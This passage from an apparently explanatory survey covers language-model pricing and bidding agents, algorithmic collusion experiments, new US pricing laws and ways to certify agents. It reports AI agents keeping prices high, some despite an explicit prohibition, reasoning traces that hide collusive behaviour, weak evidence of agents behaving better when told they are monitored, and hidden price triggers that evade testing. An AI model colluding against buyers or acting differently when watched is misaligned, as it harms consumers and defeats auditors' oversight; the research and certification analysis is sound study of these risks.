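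For example, suppose costs are zero, prices are in whole cents up to 1.00, and each buyer will pay up to 1.00 and buys from the cheaper seller. Competition would drive the price down to a cent or two. Instead, seller 2 charges 1.00 in a random half of the rounds and 0.49 in the other half. Seller 1 could win every buyer by charging 0.48, but it earns slightly more, 0.495 per round, by charging 0.99 and selling only when seller 2 charges 1.00. A low-regret program will learn to charge 0.99. Seller 2 then earns 0.245 per round, and buyers pay 0.74 on average.

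Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that something similar happens whichever low-regret program seller 1 uses, as long as seller 2 earns at least as much as it would from random pricing. Their calculations suggest that prices reach at least 74% of the monopoly level. If seller 1's program has low calibrated regret, seller 2 can choose its price distribution so that neither seller would gain by switching to another program. The researchers conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include strategies without threats.

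In the 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues reply that the audit would catch seller 2. In the example, seller 1 always charges 0.99, so seller 2 could have earned 0.98 in every round by charging 0.98. Seller 2's calibrated regret is 0.735. They add that if both sellers' calibrated regret vanishes, their joint behaviour approaches a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game, so prices can't stay supracompetitive.

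Seller 2 could object that it is already optimising. If it charged 0.98 in every round, seller 1's program would learn to charge 0.97, and the profit would disappear. The regret formula leaves out this reaction, just as it leaves out the grim trigger's retaliation. Whether seller 2 is colluding therefore depends on whether a seller may take its rival's learning into account when setting prices. The reply also requires the regulator to audit both sellers. If only seller 1 has to submit its records, that seller passes the audit with a regret of 0 while buyers pay 0.74.

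## Language-model agents as bidders, sellers and negotiators

Once a Q-learning program stops learning, it is a table with 225 states, and an auditor can compute the best response to it exactly. An agent built on a language model has no such table. Its owner writes instructions in ordinary language, and the surrounding software turns the market's history into text, sends it to the model, and extracts a price, bid or offer from the reply.

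A table of the agent's strategy, with one entry per history, would be far too large to write down. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), each pricing agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds. Even if each seller had only 15 possible prices, there would be 225¹⁰⁰ histories, or about 10²³⁵. Each agent also read notes it had written for itself in the previous round, so its behaviour could keep changing without the model being retrained.

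Language models normally draw their replies at random, so the same prompt can lead to different prices. An auditor has to estimate how likely each price is instead of looking up a single action. The estimate holds only for one set of instructions, because changing a sentence in them can change the prices.

Negotiating agents are even harder to analyse because they can write anything. In one bargaining experiment, the software counted a deal only when the word ACCEPT appeared on its own line, so it missed two deals that the agents had clearly made. A model checker needs a state labelled "deal", and with free text someone must first decide which messages lead to that state.

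### Rules for messages between agents

One response is to restrict the messages agents can send. Agents from different owners increasingly communicate through shared standards, such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which more than 150 organisations have adopted. A2A lets agents find each other, delegate tasks and negotiate. It specifies how messages travel, but it doesn't require a negotiation to be efficient or individually rational.

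In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Wael Albayaydh and Rui Zhao add negotiation rules on top of A2A. For alternating offers, each message must be an offer, an acceptance or an exit, turn numbers must increase by one, and nobody may change the deadline. For a sealed-bid auction, no bid may reach another bidder before the auction closes. Each bidder also sends a scrambled version of its bid in advance, so it can't change the bid later.

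A layer of software between the agents checks each message before delivery. If a message breaks a firm rule, the layer returns it to the sender with an error. If a message is legal but looks like a mistake, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its previous one, the layer delivers it with a note. The layer also records everything.

The rules also need checking. In Albayaydh and Zhao's format, an offer states what share of each item the sender wants, and the two sides' latest demands for an item must not total more than 1. Applied literally, this rule prevents haggling. If one side opens by demanding 0.9, the other can demand at most 0.1, so whoever moves first can claim nearly everything. A model checker could find this flaw before any agent used the rules.

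### Bargaining and bidding under the rules

Albayaydh and Zhao tested two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 4 Scout. In the bargaining task, two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. Agent 1 gets 2 points for each unit of A and 1 for each unit of B, and agent 2 gets the reverse. The combined score is highest, at 400 points, when agent 1 gets all of A and agent 2 gets all of B. Splitting both goods equally gives 300 points, or 75% of the maximum.

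Each model played 30 trials in each of three conditions. The last two columns cover only the trials that the software counted as deals:

| Model | Condition | Deals | Average share of maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Message rules, no checks | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Message rules with checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
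| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Message rules, no checks | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Message rules with checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

Llama 3.1 8B did little better on average than an equal split. The message rules brought the deal rate to 100% even without checks, so the checking layer could not raise it further. The initial deal rate of 90% should be about 97%, because the researchers read the three failed conversations and found real deals in two of them. The clearest benefit of checking was much less variation in Llama 3.1 8B's results. Llama 4 Scout's drop from 6.6 to 5.8 points is small enough to be chance.

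In a harder task, three agents had to agree on who would do each of five jobs, and they succeeded in only 1 of 24 trials.

The auction used the second-price rule, with three bidders who valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. Llama 4 Scout, as the bidder with the highest valuation, bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B bid 90 in only one of 30, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. With both models, the item went to the bidder who valued it most in every trial.

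Llama 3.1 8B's misreports were harmless only because of the other bidders' valuations. If the rivals bid truthfully, any bid above 65 wins at a price of 65. A bid of 75 would have given up a gain of 10 against a rival who bid 80, and a bid of 100 would have won the item at a loss of 5 against a rival who bid 95.

Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that an auction's guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to the behaviour of language models. Strategy-proofness is a property of the auction's rules and doesn't guarantee how bidders will behave. The perfect score of 30 truthful bids in 30 trials is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it is compatible with a misreport rate of nearly 10% and covers only one valuation and one set of instructions.

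### What a check on each message can guarantee

A run-time check examines only the current negotiation, whereas a proof covers every negotiation that could occur. If a model misbehaves only after a rare sequence of messages, the check can't detect the problem until that sequence occurs.

Even then, the checking layer can't check some properties. Strategy-proofness compares a truthful run with an untruthful one, and the layer observes only one of them. It also has no access to the bidder's valuation, so it can't determine whether a bid of 75 is honest. It can enforce a deadline, but it can't refute "eventually a deal", because a deal could still follow however long the talks have lasted.

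A layer that blocks every message that breaks a rule guarantees that no agent receives one, whichever model or instructions the sender uses. The property "always, no bidder has received a rival's bid before the close" then holds however the agents behave, provided that the layer's code is correct and the agents have no other way to communicate. The code is an ordinary program, so the usual verification tools apply to it, though not to the models.

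An owner can get stronger guarantees from a private software layer that stores the owner's limits. If a seller won't accept less than 4, the software can block any acceptance below 4, so any sale is individually rational for the seller no matter what the model writes. In a second-price auction, the software could replace every bid with the owner's valuation, which would guarantee truthful bidding but make the language model unnecessary for that step.

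### High prices without training

Neither kind of layer would stop sellers from keeping prices high, because posting a high price breaks no rule about messages. Fish and colleagues began research on this problem by putting GPT-4 in the market Calvano and colleagues used for Q-learning. In that market, a unit costs 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92.

Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The agents didn't know the demand formula or that their rival was a program, and they could communicate only through prices. The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One added that the agent should not take actions that undermine profitability. The other added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more.

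Both versions led to supracompetitive prices. Prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds with the reminder about selling more. With the reminder about profitability, they were substantially higher, and total profit came close to the monopoly level. The reminder about selling more didn't teach the agents anything new, since agents with either version answered yes in all 20 trials when asked whether undercutting usually sells more.

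Fish and colleagues tested whether agents kept prices up to avoid a price war by returning to early rounds of finished runs and replacing an agent's notes. A sentence about avoiding price wars raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, and a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Each replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain the opposite effects.

These results don't show that undercutting would have been unprofitable. With the profitability reminder, an agent whose rival cut its price by 0.10 lowered its own price by only about 0.01 in the next round, on average. This is much milder than the grim trigger's response, although it could build up over several rounds. For Q-learning programs, the exact best-response calculation showed whether undercutting was profitable, but nobody can run that calculation on 10²³⁵ histories.

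The wording also affected profits in repeated first-price auctions. Two GPT-4 bidders had the same valuation v, so competition should push their bids up to about v and leave them almost no profit. They earned an average of 0.115v per round when reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.006v when reminded that higher bids win more often, with 12 runs for each reminder.

The pricing result extends beyond GPT-4. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profitability reminder. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79, and profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

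### Telling agents not to collude

An obvious remedy is to put a prohibition in the instructions. Three studies tried something like this in the same market and got very different results. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer and colleagues, 2026) used a small reasoning model from DeepSeek. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

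| Study | Model | Added text | Runs | Price without it | Price with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemer and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Avoid collusion | 20 | 1.67 | 1.90 |
| Garra | DeepSeek-V3.1 | The market is monitored | 7 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| Keppo and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Avoid collusion | 5 | 2.31 | 1.04 |

The profits suggest that the sellers in the first row were confused rather than defiant. When Riemer and colleagues told them not to collude, their score on the scale from competitive to monopoly profit fell from 0.44 to 0.19, and the margin of error for 0.19 includes 0. When the instructions also defined a cartel, the average price rose to 2.07, which is above the monopoly price, and the profit score fell to 0.01, barely above the competitive level.

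These prices are above the competitive level, but they don't look like those of a successful cartel. Riemer and colleagues think the extra text makes this small model less rational, and they report that similar prompts work better on GPT-5.4. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a prohibition can fail, but weak evidence that reasoning models in general collude despite one.

GPT-5-mini overreacted in the other direction. At a price of 1.04, each seller makes about a tenth of its competitive-equilibrium profit. An owner who noticed this would have a strong reason to delete the prohibition. Keppo and colleagues also point out that an authority may be unable to verify what a firm's instructions contain.

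Riemer and colleagues found that the agents' written reasoning was a poor guide to how collusively the agents behaved, so it is not a dependable substitute for examining their prices.

### Changing payoffs, entry and the model itself

Garra compared the warning with two stronger measures. Each condition had seven runs with each of Fish and colleagues' two reminders. The table gives the results for the profitability reminder, which led to higher prices in every condition. The score puts the competitive price at 0 and the monopoly price at 1:

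| Condition | Average price | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| Warning in the instructions | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| Additional seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 |

Under expected damages, each seller built up a liability while its price was above the competitive level. In every round the simulated regulator subtracted part of this liability from the seller's profit, and the share it took grew with the average market price. The agents didn't know the formula and saw only that high prices earned less than before. The method worked well in the simulation, but a real regulator would need to know the competitive price to calculate the damages.

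In the last condition, a third seller set random prices around 1.47. Its presence lowered the competitive price for the other two to about 1.38, and they charged even less. The score in the table is relative to this new competitive price. Garra notes that the effect combines ordinary competition with disruption of the two agents' coordination.

Another approach changes the model's internal activations. Riemer and colleagues calculated the typical difference in activations between rounds that led to higher profits and rounds that led to lower ones. Shifting the activations in the competitive direction brought the average price down to 1.49, and the method also worked with three sellers and with other price scales. The opposite shift made prices more collusive than anything else they tried, with a profit score of 0.78. The method requires access to the model's weights.

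### Different sellers and more sellers

Most of these experiments pit two copies of the same agent against each other, while real competitors may use different models, data and goals. Keppo and colleagues tested such differences with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, using ten runs per condition and up to 1,000 rounds per run. They set an agent's patience by stating a discount factor in its instructions, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for one meant to consider only the current round.

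| Sellers | Price above the competitive 1.47 |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Only one can see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Language model and frozen Q-learning program | 2% |
| Language model and Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Patient agents based on a 32B and a 14B model | 21% |
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |

A difference in model size hardly affected the final price. In a typical run, the larger model held a steady high price, and the smaller one gradually learned to follow it. Models of different sizes took 458 rounds on average to reach a stable price, compared with 195 for two equal models.

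The Q-learning results may reflect Q-learning more than language models. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that frozen Q-learning programs lost most of their high prices when paired with programs from other training runs. A language model is also a partner that such a program has not trained with.

GPT-5-mini agents showed the same pattern at higher prices. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price, and differences in patience or data reduced this markup to 36% and 42%, respectively. Even with the 36% markup, the price of 2.00 was above the monopoly price.

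Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of sellers. They report prices 36% above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11% with four and 3% with five, but all these percentages use the competitive price for two sellers. More sellers mean a lower competitive price. If the rest of the demand formula stays the same, solving it for each number of sellers gives:

| Sellers | Observed price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Score from 0 to 1 |
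|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

The three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price. The five sellers never settled on a stable price, but even their lowest final price averaged about 15% above the competitive level for five sellers. Adding a fourth and fifth seller still reduced prices considerably.

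### The same kind of model in different software

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies the software around the language model. In its main market the products are identical, so customers buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers who tie for the lowest price split the sales. Competition should push prices down almost to cost.

They compared two designs. In the first, the model reads the full price history, including its rival's prices, and sets one price every round. In the second, the model reads a summary of its own results and assigns a probability to each possible price, and the software draws prices from this distribution for the next 25 or 50 rounds. The second design costs less to run because it calls the model less often.

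When two agents with the first design met, prices stayed high and customers kept only 15% of the total gains from trade. With the second design, prices fell close to the competitive level and customers kept 95%. The results come from five runs of the first design and ten runs of each version of the second.

Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market like Fish and colleagues' to find out which difference mattered, running each variant five times. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the model chose probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved the score on the scale from competitive to monopoly price. The complete second design lowered the score to 0.13. These results agree with Keppo and colleagues' finding that prices fall when one seller can't see the other's past prices.

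Hiding prices is not a reliable remedy, however. In one mixed market with Gemini 3 Flash, a seller of the first design kept returning to a high price. Its rival couldn't see that price, but its own sales continued as it charged more, so it raised its price to just below the first seller's. The lowest price on offer averaged 0.26 in the final 100 rounds. Competition would give at most about 0.13, and the highest allowed price was 0.36. When both sellers could see each other's prices, the average was 0.356.

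Adding sellers didn't always lower prices in this market either. With three agents of the first design, prices averaged 0.26 at the end, but with four they stayed at the maximum of 0.36. Two agents based on GPT-5.6 Terra also kept prices near the maximum. Each of these mixed or larger markets was run only once, so the results don't show how often these outcomes occur.

Sellers may adopt such agents even where prices don't rise. In ten runs of 2,000 rounds against each of four standard learning algorithms, the second design earned between 71% and 72% of the total profit, mostly by undercutting the algorithms while they were still exploring. The first design had no such advantage against some algorithms that use the rival's observed price. One of these algorithms took 71% of the profit by pricing just below the language model, which kept its prices high.

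### What can still be proved

An experiment tests one combination of model, instructions, software and rivals. A theorem that reasoning agents always reach an equilibrium would be more general, but it would not establish that they compete, because always pricing High and always pricing Low are both equilibrium outcomes in the repeated pricing game.

Such a theorem would also need assumptions about the agents, typically that they learn to predict their rivals and then choose nearly the best response. The impatient agents in Keppo and colleagues' experiments provide a simple test of the second assumption, because their only task is to maximise the current round's profit. Two agents based on the 32B DeepSeek model charged 1.472, almost exactly the equilibrium price. Two based on GPT-5-mini charged about 1.05, although they had not been told to avoid collusion. In this market, a seller whose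 rival charges 1.05 can more than triple its profit by charging about 1.33. The assumption therefore held for the DeepSeek agents but failed for the GPT-5-mini agents, even in this very simple setting.

For agents that do care about the future, Bichler and colleagues describe an equilibrium test that would require that, in every situation that keeps recurring, no seller could gain much by switching to any other strategy while its rivals keep responding as they do now. With language models, an auditor can only try some of the alternative strategies. Finding one with a large enough gain refutes the equilibrium claim, but failing to find one doesn't prove it, as with the search for profitable lies in neural auctions.

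Bichler and colleagues built a simpler imitation of the agent in their second design, which is easier to analyse. The imitation keeps most of its previous price distribution, favours prices that recently earned well and rarely tries higher ones. In repeated simulations, it reproduced the agent's final prices more closely than the alternatives they tested. It explains why this design tends to undercut, but a proof about the imitation would not apply to the language model without a proven bound on the difference between them.

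The most promising target for proof is the program around the language model, which determines when to consult the model and what to do with its answer. This program can be short and have finitely many states, so a model checker could verify, for instance, that it never posts a price below cost and never sends a payment before an acceptance. Such a proof allows for any reply from the language model, so it remains valid when the owner changes the model's instructions or the provider updates the model.

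A workflow can even limit calibrated regret. The program can keep a running total of the seller's regret and permanently switch pricing to a proven low-regret algorithm once the total reaches some limit R. Whatever the language model did before the switch, the total regret is at most R, plus the most a single round can add, plus the algorithm's own regret. The average regret per round therefore approaches 0 as the number of rounds grows. In the small pricing game, where each High price adds 1 to the total, a limit of 100 would let the model charge High 100 times before the algorithm replaced it.

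To keep the total, the program needs figures for what the seller would have earned at other prices. These are easy to calculate in a small game, but in a real market the program has to estimate them. The guarantee also covers only one seller. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that a rival can keep prices high against a low-regret program without making threats.

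## Whether deployed agents could be certified

A certificate is checkable evidence that a stated agent or mechanism has a stated property under stated assumptions. A regulator or a trading partner wants something more direct, such as "this agent won't collude in this market". Getting from the evidence to that claim takes five premises:

1. The formula says what the owner or regulator means.
2. The model matches the agent that runs.
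3. The certificate covers the other agents in the market, by allowing any behaviour, by assuming equilibrium behaviour or by naming them.
4. The check finishes.
5. The agent stays the same after updates, retraining and new prompts.

If any of these is false, the proof may still be correct, but it no longer supports the claim.

### Collusion in formulas and collusion in law

The first premise is weakest when the claim is about collusion. Formal definitions are based on prices, threats and regret, while the law generally requires an agreement. Hartline and colleagues describe how American courts came to insist on one. Rulings in 1939 and 1946 found illegal collusion without any explicit agreement, but in 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices up just by recognising their shared interests, as "not in itself unlawful". A court may still infer an agreement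 from parallel prices, but only with further evidence that tends to rule out independent decisions.

An agreement to fix prices, on the other hand, is illegal in the United States even if it fails to raise them. In the pricing game, the legal and formal tests therefore disagree in both directions:

| What happens | High prices? | Threat of punishment? | Each seller's calibrated regret | Unlawful agreement? |
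|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs learn the grim trigger on their own | Yes | Yes | 1 | Generally no |
| Two crude programs always charge High | Yes | No | 1 | Generally no |
| The owners agree to charge High, then both cheat | No | No | 0 | Yes |

No formula about prices can detect the agreement in the last row, since the prices are those of ordinary competition.

One reply is that a certificate can leave the question of legality to lawmakers and establish whatever property they choose, provided somebody can check it. Hartline and colleagues quote Judge Stephen Breyer, who explained in 1988 why courts tolerate tacit collusion. He didn't think it was desirable, but he thought no court could enforce an order telling a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". Calibrated regret comes close to defining such an order, because it compares a seller's prices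 with the alternatives while holding rivals' prices fixed. A legislature would still have to adopt it, and none of the statutes and bills below does.

### What the new pricing laws forbid

California's AB 325 stays closest to the traditional approach. Its main provision, *Business and Professions Code section 16729*, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or another commercial term. Using one is unlawful if it is part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or if the user coerces someone else into adopting the recommended price. The competitor data need not be secret, so two shops that license the same repricing agent and let it read each other's public prices would appear to be using a common pricing algorithm. They would break this law only if there were also an agreement or coercion.

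California's law on common pricing algorithms took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*. An earlier draft would have banned algorithms that rely on nonpublic competitor data, but Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025) reports that legislators dropped that rule. They did make it easier to sue. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* explains that plaintiffs under California's antitrust law no longer have to allege facts that exclude independent action, though plaintiffs in federal court generally do. The law does not cover a firm that uses only its own pricing tool, even if that tool and a competitor's own tool both learn to keep prices high.

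New York went further, but only for rents. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) covers software that performs a "coordinating function", meaning that it collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them by computer, and recommends rents or other lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such recommendations counts as having made an unlawful agreement. A court therefore needs evidence about the software and what the landlord knew, but no evidence that landlords talked to each other.

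That provision took effect on December 15, 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025). RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, sued, and on September 29, 2026, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction that still blocks the provision. The judge held that recommendations are commercial speech even when software generates them. The state therefore has to show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its purpose, and RealPage is likely to establish that it can't. Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* notes that the court called this a "close call". Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction* reports that the attorney general has asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage has opposed the request. The injunction does not cover a separate provision against those who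 facilitate agreements between landlords by supplying the software.

Three federal bills take different approaches:

- The U.S. Senate's *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025* would ban any pricing algorithm that uses, or was trained with, nonpublic competitor data. If two or more firms in a market used such an algorithm, courts would presume an agreement. The tracker PolicyRisk still listed the bill as merely introduced in late August 2026.
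- The End Rent Fixing Act would make it automatically illegal for landlords to hire a company that coordinates rents, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office's *The End Rent Fixing Act of 2025*. Its sponsors reintroduced it in November 2025.
- The U.S. House of Representatives' *Housing Price Transparency Act* (2026) would only require people who set rents with an algorithm to disclose that they do. It went to a House committee on August 17, 2026, as FastDemocracy's *HR 10110* (2026) records.

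The ban on nonpublic data is the easiest of these rules to turn into a formula. A pricing program obeys it if any two runs with the same public data and the same data about the owner's business post the same price, even when the nonpublic data about competitors differ. This condition has the same two-run form as the truthfulness property that Barthe and colleagues verified for auctions, and a verifier can prove it for one agent at a time, whatever its rivals do.

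The formula covers only what the program reads while it runs. The bill also forbids *training* on such data, and a language model's weights do not reliably show where its training text came from. A seller who only uses the algorithm could rebut the presumption with clear and convincing evidence that it could not reasonably have known. A developer's records of its training data might help with that, but someone would have to trust those records.

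The same bill would give a firm 30 days after a request from the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission to explain how its algorithm sets prices and what data it uses. A senior officer would have to certify under penalty of perjury that the report is accurate. An officer can truthfully describe the data and prompts of a language-model agent, but it is much harder to give an accurate account of the "rules or processes" by which the model arrives at a price.

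### Is the certified program the one that runs?

A company could submit one program for inspection and run another. Even if it submitted the right program, inspectors might learn little from it. Hartline and colleagues list three drawbacks of reading source code: it requires expensive experts, it may expose trade secrets, and it reveals little about how a deep neural network behaves.

A platform can keep operators from swapping in a different program by running the certified file itself and accepting prices only from that file. It would identify the file by a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number that in practice changes whenever the file does. Generating the program from verified definitions, as Caminati's team did for a combinatorial auction, makes the code less likely to differ from the model.

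Neither measure helps much when the program queries a language model on somebody else's server, because the model is not in the file. The certificate must then either specify a fixed copy of the model or prove that the property holds for every reply the model could give.

### Which rivals does it cover?

The safest assumption about the other agents is that they could behave in any way. This assumption works for properties the agent controls by itself, such as never selling below cost, but not for whether prices will stay competitive, since that depends on what the rivals charge.

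Assuming that agents play an equilibrium allows stronger claims, but the repeated pricing game has some equilibria with High prices and others with Low prices. Real agents may not play any of them. For example, two agents based on GPT-5-mini, told to care only about the current round, priced far below the one-shot equilibrium.

A named list of rival programs avoids both problems until someone new enters the market. The number of cases to check also grows quickly with the length of the list, because coordination can depend on the particular combination of programs. In a market with five sellers, a list of 50 rival programs allows 292,825 different combinations of four rivals, if several sellers may run the same program.

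Hartline and colleagues would restrict certificates to properties that a seller can satisfy whatever its rivals do. They consider this essential to any definition of non-collusion, since otherwise a seller could break the rule because of its rivals' conduct. A certified seller can therefore still be part of a market with high prices. In the example from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, one seller had no regret while buyers paid 0.74 for something that cost nothing to make.

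### Will the check finish?

For some combinations of memory and private information, no algorithm can decide every case. Kerber and colleagues explain how the choice of logic affects this. Propositional logic, which only combines facts that are true or false, allows "push-button" checking, in which a program always reaches a verdict without expert help. First-order logic adds statements about all bidders or all prices. A program can then find a proof whenever one exists, but may run forever when none does, so an auditor still waiting for a result can't tell whether there is a proof to find.

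Fixing quantities such as the number of bidders often makes fully automatic verification possible again. For example, "every losing bidder pays nothing" is a first-order statement about any number of bidders. For three bidders, it becomes three propositional clauses, one per bidder, of the form "bidder 1 wins or bidder 1 pays nothing".

The better reply is that finding a proof is a different task from checking one. The search may fail, but a finished proof has finitely many steps, and a program can check them one by one. A regulator can therefore refuse a certificate until someone supplies the proof, so the applicant bears the risk of an endless search. Designers can also choose mechanisms whose proofs are easy to find. Barthe and colleagues describe work by Simina Brânzei and Ariel Procaccia on placing a facility on a line when people report their own locations. In that setting, linear programming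 can efficiently verify truthfulness for mechanisms written as decision trees.

### Updates, retraining and new prompts

A proof about an agent covers only the version that was verified, and software changes often. Language-model agents can change even without an update, as those in Fish and colleagues' experiments did through the notes they wrote for themselves.

The simplest rule is that any change voids the certificate. This is practical if a new check takes seconds, but not if it takes months. Alternatively, a certificate could remain valid after a change if the property is proved for every possible output of the part that changes. This limits the property to what the unchanged part can enforce. The Senate bill is weaker. It requires the firm's report to list any changes made between the request and the officer's signature, but does not address later changes.

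### Four designs and what they cost

A certificate can be attached to the market's rules, to a whole program, to a small module inside the agent, or to the agent's record in tests. Each choice makes some of the premises cheap and others expensive:

| Design | Meaning | Match with what runs | Other agents | Finishing the check | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the market's rules | Truth is a best choice, but bidders may not tell it | The operator must run the verified rules | Any behaviour, but not joint deviations | The designer proves it once | New proof only when the rules change |
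| Proof-carrying program | Whatever the owner can prove | The recipient must know that this program is the one that runs | Any behaviour or a stated list | The owner searches, the recipient only checks | New proof for every version |
| Verified module | What the module does with its inputs, not whether they are true | The module must be the only route to the market | Any behaviour | Easy, because the module is small | The language model and prompt can change freely |
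| Behavioural tests | Prices in markets where the competitive price is known | The testers run the actual agent | Only the rivals in the tests | Always finishes, but covers a sample | Any change voids it |

A proof about the rules takes the least work where it applies, because one proof covers every bidder. But it requires someone to set the rules, and no one does that in a market where sellers simply post prices.

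Proof-carrying programs would extend Barthe and colleagues' idea of machine-checkable certificates from auctions to agents. For example, a buyer's negotiating program would come with a proof that it never withdraws an offer, and the seller's software would check the proof before talks begin.

The drawback is that disclosing a program can reveal its owner's limits. If a seller can read in the buyer's program that the buyer will pay up to 10, the seller will ask for 10. The buyer can avoid this by keeping the limit outside the program and proving the property for every possible limit. In pricing, a rational seller that knows its rival runs the grim trigger keeps its own price High, so publishing pricing programs could make collusion easier to establish. Proofs about pricing programs should therefore go to a regulator or a platform rather than to rivals.

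In the verified-module design, the language model reads and estimates, and a short program places the bids. For a second-price auction, the model might estimate what an item is worth to the owner, while the module checks that the estimate lies within the owner's limits and bids exactly that amount. One can prove that the bid always equals the estimate, but not that the estimate matches the item's actual worth to the owner. If the model consistently reports 75 for an item worth 90, the module bids 75 and the proof still holds.

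The module must limit the prices the model may choose for the proof to guarantee anything, but if it leaves the model no choice, the owner is paying for a language model that has no effect. Hartline and colleagues' audit has a similar gap, since a seller can pass by acting as though its costs were higher than they are. The obvious safeguard is to take costs from the seller's accounts rather than from the model.

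### Certification by testing

Riemer and colleagues think that for reasoning agents, tests are the only option left. They argue that regulators should presume that such agents will collude and require firms to show otherwise before the agents make market decisions. They don't design a full certification, but they set out what it would need:

- The test markets must stay off the public internet and change often, so that nobody can train a model to pass.
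- Testers measure the prices and profits the agent achieves, and ignore its stated reasons.
- The agent must price rationally near the competitive equilibrium, and not merely fail to make high profits.
- It must face many kinds of rival, including copies of itself, known colluders and known competitors.
- The certificate covers one prompt template. Extra instructions, further training or changes to the model's activations void it, much as aftermarket modifications void a product's safety certification.

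The requirement to ignore stated reasons follows from one of their experiments. When they shifted a model's activations to make it more or less collusive, its written reasoning did not reflect the change. Another language model that read this reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout. None of seven language models used as judges tracked the change.

The rationality requirement also matters. The small DeepSeek model that had read a definition of a cartel charged more than a monopolist would but made almost no extra profit, so it would have passed a test of profits alone.

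They leave open how broad a certificate should be. A narrow one might cover one product, prompt, price range and region, while a broad one might cover a model in all its uses. Their activation shift worked on several models, which is encouraging for broad certificates. But it is easy to apply and therefore easy to undo, so they would require a certified intervention to be hard to reverse.

Testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent, a limitation that Hartline and colleagues state in the words of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. If an agent shows no collusion in 300 independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its rate of collusion under those conditions is below 1%. At a rate of 1%, an agent that reprices every hour would still set about 88 collusive prices a year.

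Deliberate concealment is harder to detect. Suppose a program raises its price only after its rival's last three prices ended in 13, 57 and 91 cents. Random test prices produce that sequence once in a million tries. Someone who has the program's code can find the condition by reading it, but if the program is a neural network, nobody can find the condition by reading the network's weights.

An agent might also recognise the test and behave differently during it, which Riemer and colleagues compare with the Volkswagen cars that ran cleanly only under test conditions. When they told their small model that its behaviour would be monitored, its average score on the profit scale fell from 0.44 to 0.28. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that such models behave better when watched. Since the model's reasoning didn't reveal collusion, they don't expect it to reveal that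 the model has noticed a test. They suggest using the model's activations to estimate whether it is treating the situation as a test, and steering it towards treating the situation as real.

### Objections to the proposal

Riemer and colleagues answer four groups of objections. One possible objection is that collusion in a tiny simulated market predicts little about real markets, which have uncertain demand, differing costs and new competitors. They reply that this objection would rule out every simulation, and that regulators can't measure collusion directly in real markets because they don't know the demand function. They add that real markets should make collusion easier, since they have stable competitors and predictable seasons. The evidence for this last claim is thin, because Keppo and colleagues found that differences in patience or in data lowered prices, and real competitors differ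 in both.

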